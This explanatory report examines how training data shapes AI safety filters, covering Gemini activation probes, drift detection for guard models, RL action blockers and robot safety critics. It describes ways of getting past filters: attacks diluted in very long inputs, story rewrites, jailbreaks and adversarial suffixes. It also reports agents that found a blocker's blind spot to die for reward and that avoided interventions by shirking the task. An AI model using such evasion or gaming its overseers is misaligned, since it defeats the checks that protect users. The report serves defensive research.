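A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity instead of the text. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same task, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to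 run. Anthropic's newer classifiers also use a probe to keep costs low.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each of a token's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. This gives one score per token, which the probe then combines into a score for the whole input.

### Training, validation and test sets

Requests for help with a cyberattack resemble questions from security professionals, and both resemble ordinary programming requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore collected several kinds of safe and harmful prompts, but trained their probes on only some of those kinds.

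| Kind of prompt | Used for training | Used to set the threshold | Used for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: short everyday prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safe: short security questions that resemble attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safe: conversations about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safe: very long programming requests | No | No | Yes |
| Harmful: short attack requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful: conversations that turn into attack requests | Yes | No | Yes |
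| Harmful: attack requests inside very long inputs | No | No | Yes |
| Harmful: attack requests in known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Harmful: attack requests that Gemini rewrote as stories | No | No | Yes |

The training set was small, with 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 everyday prompts and 41 conversations that turn into attacks. The paper gives no separate count for the safe security questions, so the team may have counted them with the attacks.

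The very long programming requests averaged over 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. The team made them by adding code from public repositories to a short request. In the harmful versions, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

The activations for so many tokens don't fit in the memory of Google's AI chips all at once. The team did train one probe on long inputs for comparison, but had to build a system to move the data in and out of memory, and training cost 22 times as much. The extra cost would add up over many training runs, because the team trained each design from 100 random starting points and automatically searched through about 2,500 designs.

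### Setting the threshold

For each probe, the team chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted average of error rates on the validation set. The weights were 50 for the false-alarm rate on everyday prompts, 5 for each miss rate, and 2 for the false-alarm rate on safe security questions. The validation set contained only everyday prompts and short attacks, so the weight for safe security questions had no effect on the threshold.

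These weights apply to error rates, not individual errors. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the rule treats one miss as about 1,000 times as bad as one false alarm, even though the false-alarm rate has ten times the weight of the miss rate. The paper's overall test scores don't match its published error rates under the stated weights, but they do if each miss rate has a weight of 2, which would lower the figure of 1,000 to 400. It is unclear which weight the team used to set the thresholds.

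The team first tried giving misses a fifth of the weight it later used. With the lower weight, the probe design it eventually selected blocked 0.2% of everyday prompts and missed 17% of short attacks. With the later weight, it blocked 0.7% and missed 9%. Changing the weight may also have changed which of the 100 trained copies scored best, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

### Diluted attacks and stray tokens

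The table shows how the main designs performed on short and very long inputs. Except where noted in the table, the probes were trained only on short inputs.

| Classifier | Everyday short prompts blocked | Safe long inputs blocked | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
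| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Highest token score (MultiMax) | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| Trained as an attention probe, used with the highest token score | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| Highest 10-token window (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Design found by automated search | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

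Averaging over all tokens dilutes a short attack. If 100 harmful tokens sit among 900,000 ordinary ones, they make up about one part in 9,000 of the average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the ordinary tokens in a long input can still outweigh the harmful ones. Suppose each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. The 100 harmful tokens would then have 99% of the total weight among 900 ordinary tokens, but only 10% among 900,000.

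Using the highest token score avoids dilution but gives a long input many more chances to cause a false alarm. Suppose one in a million ordinary tokens scores high enough to trigger a block, independently of the others. A safe prompt of 1,000 tokens would then cause a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time.

As a compromise, the selected design takes an attention-weighted average within every run of 10 tokens and uses the highest of these averages. Long surrounding text can't dilute an attack, and a single stray token usually has less influence than it would alone.

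This change in architecture cut misses on long attacks from 88% to 3.0%, close to the 1.3% achieved by training on long inputs. Judging by the published percentages, the test had only about 231 long attacks, so the difference is about four prompts.

Lowering the attention probe's threshold for long inputs might also have helped. The probe blocked no safe long inputs, so the team could have lowered the threshold at least a little. The paper doesn't report how well the probe ranked long inputs, so we can't tell how many attacks a lower threshold would have caught.

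The team still needed labelled long inputs to find the problem and check the solution. The automated search, in which a system called AlphaEvolve rewrote and tested probe designs, also used long inputs to score its candidates.

### What the new designs didn't fix

The new designs helped much less with conversations and stories.

| Classifier | Attack conversations missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Safe security conversations blocked |
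|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 36% | 43% | 3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 29% | 36% | 5% |
| Highest 10-token window (selected) | 26% | 42% | 11% |
| Design found by automated search | 32% | 28% | 7% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 5% | 14% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 21% | 20% |

The linear probe with a running average caught the most attacks here, but it also blocked three quarters of the safe conversations. Flash missed fewer attacks than the better probes, but part of its advantage on conversations may also come from flagging them more readily, including safe ones.

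Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need varied training data as well as a better architecture. That is plausible, since the training set had 41 attack conversations and no stories. But they didn't retrain a probe with stories or more attack conversations, so the study doesn't show how much the extra data would help.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) provides more direct evidence that fixing some errors requires different training data. Schwarz trained probes for five language models on 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 everyday instructions, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests. He then tested the probes on 70 pairs, each containing a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic. The probes caught 94–100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69–99% of the legitimate ones.

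With new thresholds chosen on some of the pairs and tested on the rest, the two error rates still averaged 23–33%. More complex classifiers trained on the original data blocked fewer legitimate requests but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones. Probes that Schwarz trained on labelled pairs for three of the models could tell the two kinds of request apart. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but the probes hadn't learned to use it from the original examples.

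Giving more weight to examples already in the training set may not make up for missing ones. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on a collection of 18 datasets of harmful and safe prompts. The probes' AUROC was 0.996 on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts, but 0.912 on prompts from a dataset left out of training. Neither reweighting examples nor balancing the classes closed the gap.

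Changing what the probe reads can help a little. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction telling the language model to classify that message. This raised the average AUROC on attack datasets left out of training by up to about four points. Uninformative labels such as "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign".

### Noticing a mismatch after release

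DeepMind knew that its training set lacked long inputs. A developer who doesn't know what is missing has to notice the problem in live traffic, where most inputs have no labels. One way to do this is to watch for changes in the filter's scores.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a detector that compares a safety classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier set. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest difference between the two sets in the share of scores below any given value. If 95% of the earlier scores are below 0.1 but only 60% of the recent ones are, the difference at 0.1 is 0.35. The detector raises an alarm when the largest difference exceeds a limit chosen using score streams that contain no change.

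Each test stream had 500 safe prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind. Leong used four classifiers: two small ones built on the language model DeBERTa, and the guard models Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. There were five kinds of new prompt:

- paraphrased harmful prompts
- harmful prompts in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore
- harmful text inside long harmless text
- jailbreaks from public collections
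- harmful prompts with a suffix optimised to fool a classifier.

Running 20 random versions of each combination at two window sizes gave 800 tests. The detector raised an alarm on all 800 changed streams. In 694 tests (86.8%), the alarm came after the change and the matching stream without a change set off none. In the other 106, the alarm came before the change, the matching stream also set one off, or both.

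The table gives the average delay in prompts, followed by the share of unchanged 500-prompt streams that set off an alarm.

| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Long text | Jailbreaks | Suffixes | Detector's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 36.5 | 9.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 2.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 3.0% |
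| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 8.0% |

The average delay was 39.7 prompts when the detector compared 100 scores at a time and 45.6 when it compared 200. These delays are short, but the false alarms could be a nuisance on a busy service. A million prompts a day would make 2,000 streams of 500 prompts each, so false-alarm rates of 2–10% could mean roughly 40 to 190 false alarms a day.

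The detector's false-alarm rate also depends on the examples used to set its limit. When Leong set the limit using safe prompts from one source and then ran the detector on safe prompts from five sources, the rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the limit using the mixed prompts lowered it to 2.6%.

The 800 tests were much easier than real use, because each stream changed from entirely safe prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation with a smaller change, the new prompts had to make up 20% of traffic before the detector caught the change at least 80% of the time. A method that adds up small deviations over time caught it when the new prompts were only 4% of traffic, but took about 930 prompts to do so. Most of the harms in the earlier sections make up far less than 4% of traffic.

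The tests with long text provide little evidence about the problem DeepMind had, because Leong's software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each input. In 200 of the 300 examples, this cut all of the harmful text before the input reached the classifiers.

A score detector also works badly when an attack succeeds. Leong took 22 prompts whose suffixes had made DeBERTa score them as safe and ran them through the detector, which missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. It would probably also miss the long attacks that Gemini's attention probe missed, since their scores were low too. For those long attacks, a developer could simply monitor input length.

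Comparing two classifiers can reveal some of these attacks. DeBERTa scored 49 prompts with suffixes as safe. Comparing its results with Llama Guard 3's flagged 37 of them, and comparing them with Text-Moderation's flagged 46.

### Conformal adaptation

After an alarm, a developer may want to adjust the filter before anyone has labelled the new inputs. Leong tried this with conformal prediction, which lets a filter give both labels or neither when it is unsure:

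1. Take labelled examples from before the change and calculate how surprising each correct label is, as one minus the probability the filter gave it.
2. Find a cutoff that about 90% of these values fall below.
3. For a new input, keep every label whose surprise is within the cutoff. If this leaves both labels or neither, the filter abstains, and a person could decide.

Suppose the filter gives an input a 70% chance of being harmful. The surprise is 0.3 for "harmful" and 0.7 for "safe". With a cutoff of 0.5, the filter keeps only the "harmful" label. With 0.8 it keeps both labels, and with 0.2 it keeps neither.

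If new inputs resemble the old ones, the labels kept include the correct one about 90% of the time, a share called coverage. To preserve coverage when the inputs change, a second model learns to tell old inputs from new ones, and old examples that resemble the new inputs get more weight in choosing the cutoff. Unlike prior correction, which applies one adjustment to every score, this method weights each old example individually. It needs the old labels and a sample of new inputs, but no new labels.

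The next table shows coverage before the change, and after it with and without the adaptation.

| Classifier | Before | Paraphrases, without | Paraphrases, with | Jailbreaks, without | Jailbreaks, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 40% | 79% | 83% | 99% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 37% | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 18% | 19% | 54% | 56% |
| ShieldGemma | 92% | 19% | 20% | 69% | 77% |

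The adaptation helped DeBERTa a lot and the other three very little. For those three, the second model separated old from new inputs perfectly, so it treated every old example as completely unlike the new ones. The old examples therefore all got the same minimum weight, which left the cutoff almost unchanged.

Leong didn't measure how the adaptation affected false alarms or misses. In this test, every old example was safe and every new one counted as harmful, so coverage after the change is the share of harmful inputs for which the filter kept the label "harmful". For DeBERTa on paraphrases, at most 21% of harmful inputs could have received only the label "safe" after the adaptation, down from at most 60%. But the filter may have kept both labels for many of the rest, and Leong didn't report how often it abstained. The test also included no safe inputs after the change, so it can't show whether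 the adapted filter would flag more safe inputs.

Part of the failure arose because the second model had thousands of numbers describing each input for the two guard models but only a few hundred examples, which makes it easy to separate the examples perfectly. When Leong compressed each description to 32 numbers, coverage on jailbreaks rose to about 89% for both Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Leong didn't measure whether this also restores coverage on paraphrases, where the loss was largest.

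## When the filter shapes its own future data: action blockers in reinforcement learning

DeepMind deliberately left long inputs out of its probes' training set. A filter that blocks actions can create gaps in its own training data unintentionally, because nobody learns how a blocked action would have turned out.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes the state of its surroundings at each step, takes an action and receives a reward. Over many steps, it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. The agent has to make mistakes to learn, and these can be dangerous when it is driving a car rather than playing a video game, so developers may add a filter to block the worst ones. As the agent improves, it encounters different situations, so the data collected from it also change.

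### Four hours of blocking by hand

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried an early version of this on three Atari games. They defined one outcome in each game as a catastrophe: moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

For about four hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked each catastrophic action before it took effect, and the agent received a penalty for each attempt. A neural network, the blocker, then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. The team chose the blocker's threshold by trial, and could start very low and raise it until the agent could learn the game. For two of the games, they also gave catastrophic and safe examples equal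 total weight, though choosing the threshold afterwards should cancel most of the effect.

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers connected it to other agents, including one they had trained to enter the forbidden zone. A filter that only has to recognise something simple can therefore keep working when the agent's behaviour changes.

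Agents that were heavily penalized for catastrophic actions, but not blocked from taking them, kept causing catastrophes. In Pong, even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. The agent stopped attempting such actions only when the researchers froze its learning and made it always take its most probable action. A skilled agent that is still learning may therefore need a filter, even though it rarely produces the failures a filter could learn from.

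### Labelling time when failures become rare

Saunders and colleagues estimate the labelling time by multiplying three numbers:

time = seconds per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

The table applies this to Pong, where 120 catastrophes were enough to train the blocker.

| | New agent | Agent that has learned to avoid catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per label | 0.8 | 0.8 |
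| Observations per catastrophe | 166 | 100,000 |
| Catastrophes needed | 120 | 120 |
| Observations to label | 19,920 | 12,000,000 |
| Labelling time | 4.4 hours | 111 days |

The 111-day figure is for labeling around the clock. At eight hours a day, it would take 333 days to teach a network that a paddle shouldn't go near the bottom of the screen.

Labelling everything an agent does is on-distribution sampling, and it was practical here only because a new agent is so clumsy. The agent took about 200,000 frames to reach the second column. A faster learner would get there sooner, so better agents can make a filter harder to train. Catastrophes that happen late in a game also take a lot of human time to label. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent can die by walking off a ledge, the researchers estimate that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and that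 a person would need at least a year to watch them.

They suggest using agents that explore aggressively at first, or training an agent in simulation to look for catastrophes. Either would raise the share of harmful examples, much as OpenAI did by selecting traffic its model scored as likely harmful.

### Road Runner's new way to die

Agents in Road Runner often learn to die on purpose, because dying at the right moment makes them repeat part of the first level, where they earn more points than on the unfamiliar second level. The blocker was supposed to prevent these deaths, and they were very rare early in training. But after 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it.

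This spot looks different from the rest of the game, and Saunders and colleagues presume that the blocker failed there for that reason. The agent's random exploration tested the blocker millions of times, and the reward for dying reinforced any miss it found. This amounted to adversarial sampling, although the agent wasn't trying to fool the blocker. Nobody labelled the results, because the person had stopped watching after the first few hours.

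Instead of collecting more labels from later in training, which would seem the natural remedy, the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they already had and retrained the blocker. The death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. Wrong labels had apparently caused many of the deaths that one might blame on the choice of examples. The researchers don't report whether the retrained blocker recognised the corner, and some of the improvement may be luck, since an agent finds such tricks by chance. Even at the lower rate, an agent would die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

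An agent can also avoid a blocker by not doing its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lander that a supervisor stops whenever it descends too quickly near the ground. When the lander was trained only to avoid being stopped, it learned to stay away from the ground. The paper's own method also kept the lander close to an earlier policy that encoded some knowledge of the task, and it landed successfully. A filter trained on flights from the lander that stayed in the air would have almost no landings to learn from.

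### Why false alarms last longer than misses

The Road Runner blocker never learned from what happened after it took over. Continually retraining a filter on the agent's experience tends to correct the filter's misses but may not correct its false alarms.

Suppose a robot can take either of two routes, and its safety critic blocks any route whose estimated chance of failure is 10% or more.

| | Route A | Route B |
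|---|---|---|
| True chance of failure | 1% | 30% |
| Critic's first estimate | 30% | 1% |
| First decision | Blocked | Allowed |
| Estimate after many trips and retraining | 30% | About 30% |
| Final decision | Blocked | Blocked |

The critic begins by underestimating the risk of route B and overestimating the risk of route A. The robot takes route B and fails on about three trips in ten, and the critic learns from these failures to block that route. The robot never takes route A, so nothing corrects the critic's estimate for it, and both routes end up blocked. Even if a critic's first risk estimates are too low as often as they are too high, this process corrects mainly the low ones and leaves the critic too cautious.

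Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, propose this one-sided loop as a partial explanation for one of their experimental results. Their classifier labels each state safe or unsafe. The agent has to keep its total of unsafe states under a limit, so it learns to avoid states the classifier labels unsafe, even though the classifier doesn't block actions. The classifier learns from an evaluator's labels on stretches of the agent's behaviour, and the agent and classifier improve in alternating rounds.

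When the researchers kept only the latest 100,000 labelled entries, roughly two rounds' worth, the agent became too cautious. They suggest that the classifier forgets what it learned from the discarded feedback and that the agent then avoids the places where the classifier could relearn it, with each effect reinforcing the other. The experiment varied only how many entries were kept, so it can't separate these causes. Another experiment could still keep only the latest 100,000 entries but collect them from an agent that ignores the classifier. If the classifier still overestimated danger, forgetting alone would be enough to explain the result.

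Their labelling method also supplies overestimates for the loop to preserve. An evaluator marks a whole stretch unsafe if it contains a single unsafe state, and the classifier gives that label to every state in it. With enough data, its estimate that a state is safe approaches

appearances in safe stretches / all appearances.

A harmless state that appears in 30 safe stretches and 70 unsafe ones, perhaps because it lies on the way to a hazard, gets a score of 0.30, and the classifier classifies it as unsafe. If the evaluator makes no mistakes, an unsafe state never appears in a safe stretch, so in theory all the errors are false alarms. These false alarms are certain to disappear only if the evaluator labels every step separately, which takes far more work.

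Chirra and colleagues partly corrected for this by raising the limit on unsafe states, which is similar to moving a threshold. In the one task where they tried it, agents did better as the limit rose. But nobody knows the size of the overestimate in advance, and raising the limit too far allows truly unsafe behaviour. Raising the limit also doesn't teach the classifier which of its alarms were false.

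They also tried to reduce the amount of labelling needed. Their method sends the evaluator only behaviour that includes enough states unlike any labelled before. With about 2,000 labelled runs per method, this worked better than choosing runs at random or choosing the runs the classifier was least certain about. A script with access to the true rules supplied the labels, so human evaluators might do worse. The method should help with places the agent has only just begun to visit, but it can't help with places the agent avoids, because it selects from what the agent has done.

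### Outcomes that nobody sees

Banks and judges face a similar problem. A bank learns whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it grants the loan, and a judge learns whether a defendant will reoffend before trial only if the defendant is released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes it as past decisions hiding the true outcome of some cases. A literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found examples in medical testing, hiring, policing and content moderation.

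The problem affects testing too. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data available for evaluating a new system come from the decisions of the system it is meant to improve. A filter's false alarms are all among the actions it blocked, so a log of what happened to the allowed actions can contain misses but no false alarms.

Retraining on such a log can go as wrong as possible, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove with a small example. In terms of loans, it works like this:

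1. There are two groups of applicants. Group A makes up 10% and group B 90%, and everyone in both would repay.
2. The model has a single adjustable number, which can be anything from zero to some maximum. It adds the number to group A's score and subtracts it from group B's. The bank lends to anyone who scores zero or more.
3. With every outcome known, the best setting is zero. The bank then lends to everyone.
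4. If the number starts even slightly above zero, the bank lends only to group A, and all of them repay.
5. Retraining on those loans pushes the number to its maximum, because that makes the model most confident about the only people it has seen.

The bank ends up rejecting 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid, yet the model looks perfect in the bank's records. The example relies on a model too simple to give both groups a high score, so it shows that a result this bad is possible but not that it is common. The applicants never change their behaviour, so the rejections alone cause the failure.

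De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when the records contain everything that influenced the decision. Weighting, for example, needs some labelled cases of every kind, but a filter that blocks everything above a strict threshold gets no labels for those cases. It could get some by letting through a random 1% of what it would otherwise block and counting each of those cases 100 times. This is reasonable for mildly offensive posts, but for an action that might wreck a robot, it makes sense only in simulation or under close supervision.

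False alarms are easier to find in text filters, because a person can read a blocked prompt and judge whether it was harmful. Zhang and Ren found their self-harm detector's false alarms this way. Saunders and colleagues also used human judgement to label blocked actions during the first four hours, so their blocker learned from actions that never took effect. They had chosen catastrophes that a person can foresee, whereas few people could tell whether a robot's slight stumble would have ended in a fall two seconds later.

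Valdrighi and colleagues propose a different remedy for rejected cases. The developer needs only a range for the probability of each outcome, and trains the model against roughly the worst case within that range. For a common kind of model, they prove a limit on how far one round of this training can be from training with every label. The limit is proportional to the share of cases rejected multiplied by the average width of their ranges. If a filter blocks 20% of actions and the risk of each is known only to within a range 0.5 wide, the product is 0.10. Narrowing the ranges to 0.1 reduces the product to 0.02. In simulated lending, the method's results were close to those of training with every label. Outcomes from earlier, more permissive models can narrow the ranges if the risk of a given case doesn't change much from one model to the next.

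### Discarding old experience

Agents commonly store their experience in a replay buffer and train repeatedly on samples from it. The experiences the buffer keeps, and their proportions, determine what a safety critic learns.

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to discard old experience. The paper's critic, which estimates the risk of failure, is trained toward a target of 1 after a failure. After any other step, the target is the critic's own estimate for the next step, multiplied by a discount such as 0.7. A certain failure six steps away therefore counts as 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, and one seven steps away as about 0.08. With the paper's default threshold of 0.1, the critic blocks an action that is sure to end in failure within six steps but not one that takes seven.

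These targets depend on what the agent did next. Suppose a robot takes a careful step early in training, then moves at random and falls. The record makes the careful step look dangerous, although a trained robot would have walked on safely. A buffer full of early experience therefore makes the critic overestimate the danger. The researchers trained the critic on a smaller buffer of recent runs, in which it had already filtered the agent's actions. They also favoured actions that the critic rated just below its threshold, so that the data would show where the border between safe and unsafe lay. They did all this in a practice environment where failures did no harm, before moving the agent to a harder task.

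On the harder task, a simulated four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk faster, and an agent without the critic fell about three times as often. These figures are for the whole method. The closest thing to a test of one part compared results with and without continued training of the critic on new experience. With that training, the robot fell less on average during practice and earned more reward on the harder task, which Srinivasan and colleagues attribute to a less pessimistic critic. They give no figures for this comparison, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the buffer's size. The method also remained too cautious when a simulated hand had to rotate a cube. It dropped the cube less often than an agent without the critic but did the task less well.

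A small buffer seemed to reduce caution in this project but increased it in Chirra and colleagues' experiment. What the labels mean may explain the difference. A label for whether a car is off the road stays true no matter who is driving, so discarding it loses information. But whether a careful step leads to a fall depends on the agent's later actions, so that label goes out of date as the agent improves. This distinction is imperfect, because Chirra and colleagues' labels for whole stretches also depend partly on what the agent did next. Recent data can also be too narrow. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) notes that a critic rarely learns about the actions a task requires if its buffer holds only a cautious safety policy's actions.

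### Keeping old failures

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) addresses the opposite problem. As a robot learns to walk, it falls less, so a single buffer fills up with safe steps. The critic may then stop recognising falls that it recognised earlier. The method therefore uses two buffers, one for safe experience and one for experience that led to a failure. Each training batch takes 20% of its examples from the safe buffer and 80% from the unsafe one, however rarely the robot falls.

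The fixed ratio keeps failures in the training data, but it also affects how cautious the critic is. By the ratio formula, if 5% of states in use lead to a failure, a score of 0.50 from a critic trained on this mix corresponds to a real chance of about 1.3%. If the robot improves until only 0.1% of states lead to a failure, the same score corresponds to 0.025%. The critic would keep blocking roughly the same share of safe actions as real dangers became rarer, so a growing share of its interventions would be unnecessary. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the method's other training goals also affect the scores. A developer could correct for the fixed ratio by adjusting the threshold as failures become rarer.

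The unsafe buffer may also hold the kind of record that Srinivasan and colleagues discarded, in which a sensible step came shortly before an early, clumsy fall. The method limits the harm from such records by limiting the critic to a set number of steps ahead and by reducing an example's weight by 5% for each step between the state and the failure. A state 25 steps before a fall counts about 28% as much as the fall itself.

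Ju and colleagues compared their critic with a version of SafeFall, a fall predictor for humanoid robots. They tested both on a simulated four-legged robot that they pushed at random. Their paper calls a missed failure a "false positive", so the table uses this report's terms instead.

| Ground | Predictor | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Average warning before a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Two-buffer critic | 8.0% | 7.4% | 0.60 s |
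| Flat | SafeFall | 16.8% | 1.6% | 0.24 s |
| Uneven | Two-buffer critic | 17.6% | 6.1% | 0.50 s |
| Uneven | SafeFall | 24.8% | 1.3% | 0.34 s |

The two-buffer critic missed fewer falls and raised more than four times as many false alarms, as one would expect from training mostly on failures. But it also used different labels from SafeFall and combined five networks, giving more weight to the most pessimistic ones, so the buffers may not be the cause. The researchers varied how far ahead the critic looked and whether it took the robot's action as an input, but they didn't test it with only one buffer or with any ratio other than 20%. The error rates also need some caution, because they would imply an accuracy of at least 75% on the same episodes, while the paper reports 55–62% for both predictors.

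### Overestimating danger on purpose

Some developers want the extra caution. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trained a critic to overestimate the chance of failure while an agent explored. Training raises the estimate for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the buffer, so the overestimate is largest for actions the policy is likely to choose but the agent has seldom tried. Across five simulated robot tasks, this reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, while task performance remained competitive.

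An agent could easily get stuck with such a critic, because the critic most overestimates the risk of the actions it has the least data on. But the agent proposes up to 100 actions at each step, and if the critic rejects them all, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. It therefore still acts when all the rejections are false alarms, and its next round of data includes at least some of the wrongly rejected actions.

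## Robot safety filters: data from one policy, from random motion and from uniform sampling

Robotics engineers often train a safety critic before the robot starts its task, so they can choose where the examples come from. They may record a single policy, let the robot move at random, or sample states uniformly from all those it could encounter. Each method leaves different gaps in the data, which can make the critic too lenient or too cautious.

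### Safe sets and value functions

The failure set contains every state in which something has already gone wrong, such as a car touching a wall. The safe set contains every state from which the right actions can still avoid failure. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop is in neither set.

A value function gives each state a number that measures how close to failure the robot will come if it does everything it can to stay safe. The number is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside it. Suppose a car is 15 metres from a wall and can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second it needs 10 metres to stop, so its value is 15 − 10 = 5. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres, so its value is 15 − 40 = −25, and it will crash.

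For most robots nobody can write down a stopping distance, so engineers use a recursive equation:

V(s) = min{ m(s), max over actions of V(s′) }

Here m(s) is the margin, the robot's current distance from failure, and s′ is the state that follows s after an action. A state's value is the lower of its own margin and the highest value among the states the robot can reach next. A high value means the state is safe, the reverse of a guard model's danger score, so raising the threshold makes this filter more cautious.

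The simplest filter lets the working policy, which does the task, act as long as the value stays above a threshold. Below that threshold, the filter switches to a fallback policy that ignores the task and only avoids failure. A gentler filter looks for the action closest to the one the working policy proposes that still keeps most of the value of the fallback policy's action, for example 85%.

### A critic trained on one cautious policy

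LatentCBF, the method in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, is the gentler kind of filter. The researchers tested it on a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any, using two cameras. They had no equations for how sweets fall out of a bag, so they first trained a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change after an action. They then trained the critic on short runs that the world model simulated.

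In the usual method, only the fallback policy acts in these runs, so the critic gets little training on the actions that the task requires, such as lifting the bag. This is a problem for a filter, which uses the critic to evaluate the working policy's actions. It does little harm in most reinforcement learning, where the critic only has to improve the policy it is trained with.

To fix this, the researchers let the working policy act in half of the imagined runs. They tested the change by having the arm grip the closed end of the bag and make a fixed diagonal lift, which always spilled the sweets without a filter. With LatentCBF, the arm mostly slid the bag along the table instead, while with a critic trained only on the fallback policy, it moved erratically and spilled the sweets in 20% of trials. The paper shows ten runs per method, so 20% may mean only two spills.

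The proposed lift was always unsafe, so this test cannot measure a false-alarm rate. The researchers also tried only a share of one half. The remedy requires knowing the working policy in advance, so a developer who later replaces that policy may face the same problem.

The paper also reports that task success rose from 38% to 80% in a different comparison. That comparison used 60 trials per filter and a working policy that had learned both safe and unsafe ways to grip the bag.

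| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without lifting | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to the fallback policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without smoothing | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter and LatentCBF used the same critic, so their results differ because of how each filter used it. Smoothing made the margin change gradually near a spill instead of jumping from safe to unsafe, which helps the filter compare actions. No critic in the comparison was trained without the mix of policies, so the rise to 80% isn't evidence that mixing helps.

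### Adding random motion to expert runs

A world model also needs examples of failure, which a skilled or cautious policy rarely produces. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, measured the effect of adding such examples for a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle. They started with 1,000 expert runs that never entered an unsafe state, then added as many as 1,000 runs of random motion, in some of which the car hit the obstacle.

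The failure classifier in the table only detects states that are already failures, while the filter has to predict which states will lead to one. The filter's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states that it classifies correctly.

| Random runs added | Failures in the data | Accuracy of the failure classifier | Balanced accuracy of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
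| 0 | 0% | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
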